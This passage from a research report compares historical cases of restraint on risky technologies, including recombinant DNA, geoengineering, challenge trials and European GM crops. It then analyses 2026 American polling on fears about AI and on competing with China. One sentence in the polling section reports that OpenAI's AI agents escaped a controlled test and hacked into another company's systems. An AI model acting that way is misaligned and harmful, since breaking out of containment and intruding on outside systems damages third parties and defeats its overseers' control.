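Maas has the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases of restraint. He rated each for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons would transfer to advanced AI, and he calls these ratings subjective. He describes the list as unfinished and says many cases need much more analysis.

Some of Maas's examples do not fit the definition of restraint used here. His Verfassungsblog essay includes the flying shuttle, a weaving device that appeared in 1733 although weavers could have made one thousands of years earlier. The delay was not restraint, because nobody had thought of the device. Mechanised sawmills are a better example, since English investors avoided them for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had banned them. Maas also lists Project West Ford, a US plan to bounce radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. The US military put hundreds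 of millions of needles into orbit in 1963 despite astronomers' objections, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better.

AI Impacts counts only cases in which a technology was held back for the sake of others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger had studied three cases in detail by 2023. The table's estimates of what was at stake come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

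| Case | Value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, after accidents and local protests |
| Human challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Cautious ethics boards |

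AI Impacts also lists candidates it has not investigated, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

These sums are mostly gains to society, and no single government or company could have collected them. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would bring a large country a net gain of about $10 billion a year, between 0.1% and 1% of the gain to the world.

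Harrison looked for technologies that had strong commercial or military backing, that people opposed because of catastrophic risks, and whose opponents might have influenced the outcome. Harrison chose six: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and CFCs (the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer). Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of each outcome.

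| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on new genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20–40 |
| German nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
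| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These numbers are informed guesses. Harrison spent only two to five hours on most cases, though 70 to 80 on genetically modified crops. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in AI protests. The first version of the estimates treated each outcome as certain once people had protested. Harrison corrected the definition after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain.

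Harrison left out the supersonic airliner and Project Plowshare, partly because cost and technical problems may have done more than protest to stop them. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how to protest well, but it makes protest look more effective than it would in a wider sample.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Other biologists warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

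Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to splice genes into bacteria that was simple enough for many laboratories to copy. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied almost everywhere.

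In February 1975 about 140 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. The scientists agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as filtered air and sealed cabinets, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists wanted a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, to remain off limits.

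In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of containment, P1 to P4. The NIH paid for much of the country's biomedical research, so a university that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants.

People outside science had played little part in the debate over recombinant DNA until the summer of 1976. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, later extended it, and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. After months of questioning scientists on both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The council wrote the board's recommendations into law in February.

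The national rules did not stay strict for long. Experiments suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and no accident occurred. Congress debated several bills but passed none. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s they exempted most experiments.

This restraint at the research stage slowed the work but didn't end it. The voluntary pause and the one in Cambridge each lasted about seven months. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to do its experiments in a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a new company co-founded by Boyer, used chemically synthesised DNA, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and its scientists were the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would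 use the same techniques. Korzekwa cites Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government secretly breaking a norm.

The scientists who asked for the pause were also the people best placed to do the experiments, and their field was small enough that they would notice if a colleague cheated. They gave up little, because nobody was selling a product yet and they expected to resume the work. The public became involved after the pause had ended, and the board of ordinary residents in Cambridge reached much the same conclusion as the scientists.

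### Solar geoengineering

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two by putting a haze of sulphur into the stratosphere. Solar geoengineering would copy this effect, most likely by spraying reflective particles from high-altitude aircraft. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), it would cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Climate scientists knew of geoengineering for decades but mostly avoided it. The climate scientist Jessica Wan says in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) that the subject was "pretty taboo for a long time", typically because people thought it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Before 2006 researchers published only one or two papers on it a year. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, argued in the journal *Climatic Change* that scientists should study it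 seriously. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Crutzen did much to end the taboo on writing about geoengineering, but resistance to testing it outdoors remained.

In September 2011 British scientists announced SPICE, a project to test pumping water into the air through a hose held up by a balloon. They postponed the test within weeks, and more than 50 campaign groups signed a letter against it. The lead scientist cancelled the test in 2012, citing a conflict of interest over a patent. Harrison therefore thinks protest did less to stop SPICE than to stop SCoPEx.

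SCoPEx was a Harvard project to release a small amount of chalk dust into the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. The team planned a first flight from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the balloon and its equipment, without releasing any dust. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that it be cancelled. About five weeks later Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and the university ended the project in 2024.

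The timing is good evidence that the campaign stopped the flight. The flight's opponents also seem not to have been mainly worried about physical danger, because a balloon without dust could hardly have harmed the climate. *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies* identifies eight reasons for opposition, including the risk of delaying cuts in emissions, unjust power relations and the belief that nobody could govern the technology. Making the experiment safer would not address most of these objections.

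AI Impacts argues that blocking geoengineering research also blocks deployment, since governments will not use a method nobody has tested. Korzekwa notes that opponents' reasoning is circular, because they say nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, while their opposition prevents the research that could show it. But he is not surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering yet, since it would work within months or years and the damage from warming is still fairly low. The lack of outdoor research is therefore better evidence of restraint than the lack of deployment.

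It is also uncertain how much the world has given up by not using geoengineering. AI Impacts judges its risks to be much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, agrees that particles in the stratosphere could start to lower average temperatures within months, but says that models give different rainfall projections for some regions. If a war or financial crisis interrupted the spraying after several decades, the suppressed warming would return very quickly. A government might have refused because it judged these risks too high for itself, and its refusal would then not meet AI Impacts' test.

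Restraint on solar geoengineering has weakened since 2022, and some activity has moved from universities to companies. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes how Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched balloons over Mexico in April 2022, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023. A larger company, Stardust Solutions, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that the company planned outdoor tests from April 2026. It also reported that the United Nations biodiversity convention discourages large-scale geoengineering but does not explicitly prohibit small commercial experiments.

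Publicly funded research has revived too. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced about £57 million for projects that included small outdoor experiments. On 17 October 2026 a balloon took off from Esrange, the Swedish space centre where the SCoPEx team had hoped to fly, carrying a German student experiment on how chalk particles affect sunlight in the stratosphere. *Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz mit Pilzen* (2026), a press release from the German Aerospace Center, includes it among several student projects. It is unclear whether the students released any particles into the open air.

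That month more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The organisers believe that efforts to limit warming have failed, a view that was much less common when the campaigns against SPICE and SCoPEx succeeded.

Opponents can still stop individual projects. In 2024 residents of Alameda, California, forced an experiment that sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier to close, complaining that nobody had consulted them (Marcus, *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*). Church, who campaigns against solar geoengineering, reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026) that the EU's governments called in April 2026 for a moratorium on its deployment. In May the UN Environment Programme published a working paper that found no scientific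 support for using solar geoengineering as a climate solution, but called for more research. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on it and adopted neither.

Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that a single reckless actor probably could not take control of the climate, which is a common fear about geoengineering. If so, the restraint of large governments matters most. They have so far declined to deploy geoengineering, but they have faced little pressure to do so.

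### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect a much smaller group on purpose. A challenge trial can take two months, while the usual final stage of testing takes many months or years.

Doctors have a bad record with experiments that deliberately infect people. Between the 1950s and the early 1970s, American researchers infected disabled children at the Willowbrook school in New York with hepatitis. Scandals like this led Congress to pass a 1974 law establishing institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether medical research is ethical.

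An ethics board has little reason to approve a risky trial, because the public may blame its members if volunteers die, while the researchers get the credit if the trial saves lives. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) adds that researchers cannot appeal against a board's decision. Boards have nevertheless approved challenge trials for dozens of diseases, including malaria, cholera and typhoid, so this is a case of slower development rather than prohibition.

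In 2020 some 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials for COVID-19, but no such trial began until regulators had authorised several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have saved two months. It assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, when the conventional final-stage trials began. But it also says that preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, but could take as few as eight. If preparation had begun when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, eight months of it and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when the conventional trials also produced their results.

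On those figures, challenge trials would have saved time only if researchers had prepared unusually quickly or taken greater risks with volunteers. AI Impacts describes a plan that would have saved six months by exposing volunteers directly to infected people, and calls it very speculative. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another optimistic estimate, from a study that put the saving at one to eight months.

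Some specialists never thought it worthwhile to infect people deliberately in Covid-19 trials. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the physician Angela Huttner says the benefits did not justify it, and that the results of the later studies confirmed her doubts. Kirsten Lyke, a vaccine researcher, points out that the virus was so widespread in the United States that conventional trials could enrol 30,000 to 40,000 people each. AI Impacts thinks an earlier vaccine would have earned Pfizer or Moderna billions of dollars more, but Korzekwa doubts it, because demand was not changing quickly. So it is uncertain whether ethics boards prevented anything a company badly wanted to do.

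### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Recombinant DNA made it possible to give crops new genes, for instance so that soya could survive weedkiller. American farmers began planting these genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. In Europe, activists had questioned the technology since the 1980s, but most people had paid little attention.

A crisis over beef turned many Europeans against GM food. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assurances that beef was safe. Later that year American GM soya began to arrive, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. BSE had given Europeans good reason to doubt officials who said that food was safe, though none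 of these events was evidence that GM food was dangerous. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food concentrated on supermarkets. In March 1998 Iceland, a British chain, promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and by the following spring the other large British chains had made similar promises. They had little to lose, because GM soya was hardly cheaper for shoppers and tasted no better, and a shop that kept it might lose customers to one that did not. Monsanto, the American company that dominated the GM business, ran an unsuccessful $5 million advertising campaign in Europe in 1998.

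Companies needed the European Union's approval to sell a new GM crop, and a large enough group of member states could also block it. The EU approved no new GM crops for more than five years after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would oppose any more approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients. The EU adopted such rules and then, in May 2004, ended the unofficial moratorium by approving a type of sweetcorn. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay.

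Protests against GM crops in the late 1990s were often small. Harrison's research, which included consulting six historians, found none that drew tens of thousands of people. Activists attracted press coverage in other ways, such as occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes. They also had allies in government, since Green parties had joined the governing coalitions in France and Germany.

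This restraint came at the deployment stage and was very effective within Europe. In 2018 farmers in the EU grew GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But the area planted worldwide grew from about 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2018, mostly in North and South America.

Europe also continued to consume GM crops. Its livestock farmers still import large amounts of GM soya as feed, because they need the protein and Europe grows little soya. Europeans gave up GM crops in their fields and on supermarket shelves, where doing so cost little, but kept buying them for feed because doing without would have made meat and milk more expensive. This is a clear example of displacement, although companies also lost a large market and had less reason to develop crops for European farmers.

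### What the stages have in common

| Case | Stage | Who could refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Research | Leading scientists and their main funder | Slowed for months, some work displaced |
| Solar geoengineering | Research | Advisory committees, funders and local councils | Few outdoor tests, some displaced to companies |
| Human challenge trials | Development | Ethics boards | Slowed |
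| GM crops in Europe | Deployment | Supermarkets and national governments | Cultivation nearly ended, production displaced |

In each case, a few people or organisations could refuse the technology and lose little by doing so. A Harvard committee gave up one balloon flight, and a supermarket changed its soya supplier. The restraint lasted longest for GM crops, where new laws and shops' buying policies made refusal routine. The pause in recombinant DNA research ended soonest because the scientists who had called for it wanted to resume their work.

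An advantage of early restraint is that few people depend on the technology yet. But it can fail when newcomers don't need the same permission. University researchers need grants and approval from colleagues, whereas Make Sunsets needed only balloons, gas and a little money from investors. A company that wanted to sell GM maize in France could not avoid the regulator as easily.

### What the lists leave out

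None of the three collections can show how often restraint succeeds, because they leave out most technologies that people feared and built anyway, such as the hydrogen bomb and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which creates embryos in a laboratory. In the early 1970s prominent American critics called for a halt to the use of IVF in humans, and the US government withheld research money. British researchers carried on. The first baby conceived this way was born in 1978, and more than 10 million have followed.

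The numbers in this table are invented to show how much the omission can matter. Suppose people seriously opposed 100 technologies and societies held back 20 of them.

| Group | Held back | Built anyway | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 technologies | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| A collection with 15 of the successes and 5 of the failures | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| All 100, minus 8 that nobody much wanted | 12 | 80 | 13% |
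| All 100, plus 10 dropped so early that nobody recorded them | 30 | 80 | 27% |

The collection makes restraint look almost four times as successful as it was, even though every case in it is real. The third row shows the effect of removing technologies that would have failed even without opposition. The last row represents Maas's argument that observers overlook abandoned projects. He is probably right, but researchers would have to find a great many such projects to offset the failed attempts at restraint that the collection leaves out.

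People who think restraint is hopeless can also rely on a biased selection of examples. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues that powerful technologies eventually spread whatever societies do, and cites general-purpose ones such as the printing press. Historians call a technology general-purpose only after people have adopted it for many purposes, so a list of such technologies will include few that failed to spread. Even the printing press was delayed for generations in the Ottoman Empire, which had no press for Turkish books until the 1720s.

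Several technologies that were supposedly held back also had little practical appeal. Airships were slower than the aeroplanes that replaced them. Teller's ten-gigaton bomb would have been extremely heavy, and it is hard to think of a target that would have required it. In such cases, moral objections may have been sincere without affecting the result.

Weak profits make it harder to tell whether protest worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies cancel 60 per cent of unprofitable projects and 10 per cent of profitable ones, whether or not anyone protests. If people protest against 40 projects, 30 of them unprofitable, companies will cancel 19. If another 40 projects face no protests and 10 are unprofitable, companies will cancel nine. Protest will seem to have more than doubled the number of cancellations, although it caused none of them.

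After 1974, environmental groups publicised the danger that CFCs posed to the ozone layer, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But by the time governments agreed on worldwide cuts in 1987, DuPont, the largest manufacturer, expected to profit from substitutes and had come to support international limits. An American government estimate also put the benefits of cuts to the country at more than 100 times the cost. Governments might therefore have acted even if the public had shown little interest.

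Weak profits do not explain every case. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, while European governments were closing their market to new varieties. Germany's 2010 decision to extend the lives of its nuclear reactors was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners, according to a figure Harrison cites, but the government reversed it. These two cases are better evidence for the power of public opposition than most of the others in the collections.

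A fairer estimate would count every attempt of a certain kind, whatever the result. Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to allowing such a count. Maas writes that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 of them and abandoned most. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, so roughly seven in ten stopped before they had a bomb. That is a high rate of restraint, but some of these programmes had hardly begun, and American protection or pressure persuaded several governments to stop. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s partly because a small arsenal seemed expensive and of little military use. These decisions to stop also did nothing to limit the arsenals of the states that went ahead.

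Another approach is to take technologies that people worried about at a particular date and see what became of them. The 30 activities and technologies that Slovic's team asked about in the 1970s can be used for a rough check. Americans still use all the technologies on that list, including nuclear power, pesticides, handguns and spray cans, but regulators have banned some pesticides and removed CFCs from spray cans, and companies almost stopped building reactors. Everything on the list was already in use when the survey began, so the list cannot be used to estimate how many technologies people stopped at the research stage.

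## What people fear about AI and what they want done

Unlike the technologies on Slovic's list, the most powerful forms of AI are still in development, so public opinion could in principle affect how quickly companies build them. Researchers can also use polls to compare fear of AI itself with fear of a rival, usually China.

In the United States, which has the most detailed polling, fear of the technology is the more common of the two fears. But many Americans have both, and the difference in how common they are depends on whether respondents have to choose between them.

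### Slower, but still ahead of China

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 and found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The leaders of several AI companies had just called for a slowdown, which President Donald Trump opposed because he thought it would give China an advantage.

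The same poll asked how important various goals should be to the government. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But people rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important. Human control was also likely to rate highly because hardly anyone would oppose it.

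A week earlier, YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

These wishes are hard to reconcile. A person could hold both by believing that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down safely, but few Americans believe this. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 12 per cent thought in June 2026 that the United States was more advanced in AI, 36 per cent thought China was, and a third were not sure. A person could also want both countries to slow down together, but voters split 51 to 49 when Fox News (2026) asked them in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently.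 Many people have probably never had to weigh one wish against the other.

Many people thought AI was moving too fast well before September. The January figures come from a Fox News poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

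| Survey, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | Not reported |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

Pew let respondents say they were not sure. Among those who gave a view, 75 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, more than in the September poll. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in May. The polls therefore do not show a growing majority, despite what looks like a warning event that year. Over the summer, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems.

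Polls that repeat the same question show concern about AI rising slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned, up from 50 per cent a year earlier and 37 per cent in 2021. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. With only 1,277 respondents, the poll could show a rise that small by chance.

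### Questions that make people choose

Americans sound keen to race China in AI when pollsters ask only about the rivalry. In the spring of 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent gave a score of at least 6 and 37 per cent gave a 10. When rating their concern about Chinese leadership, 72 per cent also gave at least a 6. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the White House's view that America must win.

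The two surveys may have measured nearly the same opinion and summarised it differently, although Pew's figures appear to show much less enthusiasm. Only 43 per cent of Pew's respondents called American leadership extremely or very important, but another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, which probably means much the same as a score of 6 out of 10. Neither survey asked what people would give up for American leadership.

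Other pollsters have made people choose between care and speed. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether they preferred a careful approach to manage potential risks or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters/Ipsos offered a similar choice in September 2026. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, had been commissioning such questions since 2023, and Vox and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported the results.

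| Poll | Option for care | Option for speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 (Vox) | Restrict how powerful AI can become, even though American companies might fall behind China | Disagree | 67% to 14% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | A careful, controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans for care |
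| Fox News, December 2025 (Fox News) | A careful approach to manage risks | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 (The Straits Times) | Ensure that AI is safe and responsible | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |

Most of these wordings favour the careful option, because "careful", "safe" and "responsible" are words of praise and the last three questions mention no drawback to choosing it. The 2024 question also does not separate the two fears, since someone who worries about foreign adversaries could choose the careful option to keep AI away from them. In the same survey, 63 per cent wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, so fear of a rival can lead people to support some restrictions on AI.

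The 2023 question is fairer because it states what the country might lose, and respondents still favoured caution by almost five to one. It was one of five versions of the argument that America must beat China in developing AI, and most respondents rejected all five. Two months earlier the institute had asked only whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72 per cent chose slowing down and 8 per cent speeding up. The questions differ in other ways too, but mentioning China does not seem to have changed many minds.

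Change Research found a similar result more recently, when it polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, majorities supported both stricter rules and slowing China's AI development.

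This differs from 1980s polls on the nuclear freeze, in which support fell steeply if the freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Americans may fear China less than they feared the Soviet Union. They may also have little idea what second place in AI would mean, whereas newspapers had spent decades explaining what Soviet missiles could do. None of the questions in the table describes what a rival would do with its lead. If a question mentioned Chinese AI attacking American power stations, the majority for caution might well be smaller.

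### What people are afraid of

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October 2026 about the possible consequences of AI's growth. The figures in the table come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Share who see a high risk of | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
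| AI eliminating many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Of these, only extinction is clearly a dread risk. Hacking and unemployment are familiar problems that AI might make worse. Still, a third of the population is a very large share to see a high risk of extinction from any technology, though respondents were not asked how soon it might happen or what chance they counted as high.

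Fear that AI will escape control is more widespread than fear of extinction. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and a larger share worried about people using the models to harm others. In another September poll, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it and 58 per cent opposed companies building it.

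Jobs are a more settled worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans in March 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic. But when another poll, reported by RealClearPolling, asked for people's biggest concern, 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs, 24 per cent blackouts and 21 per cent job losses. Two of those answers were about electricity, which probably made power supply look like a bigger worry than it was.

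Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observed in March 2026 that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. US polling supported them at the time. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that the gap had closed. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent in 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points in two years to 50 per cent.

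Democrats and Republicans may now be moving apart on AI. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Some of that change may reflect differences between the pollsters, and CBS News found that month that views did not closely follow party. But by the autumn Trump was resisting a slowdown and had called warnings about AI a "hoax". Some Republican voters may have followed him, in which case he was shaping public opinion on AI as well as responding to it.

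Age has a clearer effect on fear of China than on fear of AI. In Pew's June survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, but only 26 per cent of those under 30 did. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to think so (54 per cent against 34 per cent). Young adults use AI far more than older ones, yet 65 per cent of those under 30 said in the ABC poll that AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of people aged 40 and over. Polls conflict on how views of AI's pace differ by age. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried about it than those over 60, while in YouGov's poll adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to call the pace about right.

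### Which fears go with support for restriction

Fear of unemployment is clearly linked to support for government limits on AI. In both March and September 2026, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict AI than to promote it. The March survey, by CBS News (2026), also found that people who would not trust AI to handle their money or drive their taxi were more likely to oppose letting the military use it to analyse intelligence. Some people may simply dislike AI and answer every question about it negatively.

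CBS asked about restricting the *use* of AI, which is different from slowing its development. A lorry driver who fears for his job might want a law against driverless lorries but have no opinion on how quickly a laboratory trains its next model. Fear of losing control of AI should be more closely tied to support for slowing development, but these polls do not measure how closely.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in seven countries, found that people who thought AI was very risky, or who knew more about it, were more likely to support regulation. Political ideology and trust in government made no detectable difference. This suggests that support for regulation depends more on what people believe about AI than on their general views of government.

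People who fear AI do not always want it restrained, however. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, Germany and China, about six military uses of AI. Some uses were lethal and some were not, and the amount of human control varied. People who thought AI beneficial were much more likely to support these uses, as the researchers had expected. To the researchers' surprise, people who thought AI risky were also more likely to support them.

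One explanation is that people share General Groves's view that if a terrible weapon is going to exist, their own side should have it. Another is that people who have thought a lot about AI both see its dangers and find military use unremarkable. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it recorded the two opinions at the same time. Even so, someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may also want the armed forces to have more of it.

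Americans also disagree about who should restrict AI. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of respondents, including 54 per cent of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee the technology, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Politicians can more easily satisfy people who want a particular reactor cancelled than people who want a slowdown but have no preferred way to get one.

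### Experiments on framing

Polls can show which opinions go together, but experiments that randomly vary what people read are better at showing whether an argument changes those opinions. Few recent experiments have tested race framing, which presents a technology as a contest that one's country must win. The most direct test comes from 2018, when "AI" meant much weaker systems.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a survey report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a test in which all participants first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first quoted a security official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted the businessman Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would cause a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the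 physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who supported one policy were hardly less likely to support the other.

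The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent by GovAI's measure, while the other two articles had little effect. The study's design doesn't support the conclusion that race framing fails and warnings work. The comparison group had also read that a race was under way, so the nationalist article could only add to that framing. And if the warning itself had changed people's minds, the Hawking article should have had a similar effect. A single effect among several comparisons could be due to chance, or Musk may have been a more persuasive messenger in 2018.

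Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common complaint that talk of doomsday distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions. In three experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, and the extinction headlines did not reduce that concern. Campaigners who warn of extinction therefore do not seem to be drawing attention away from those who campaign about bias or jobs.

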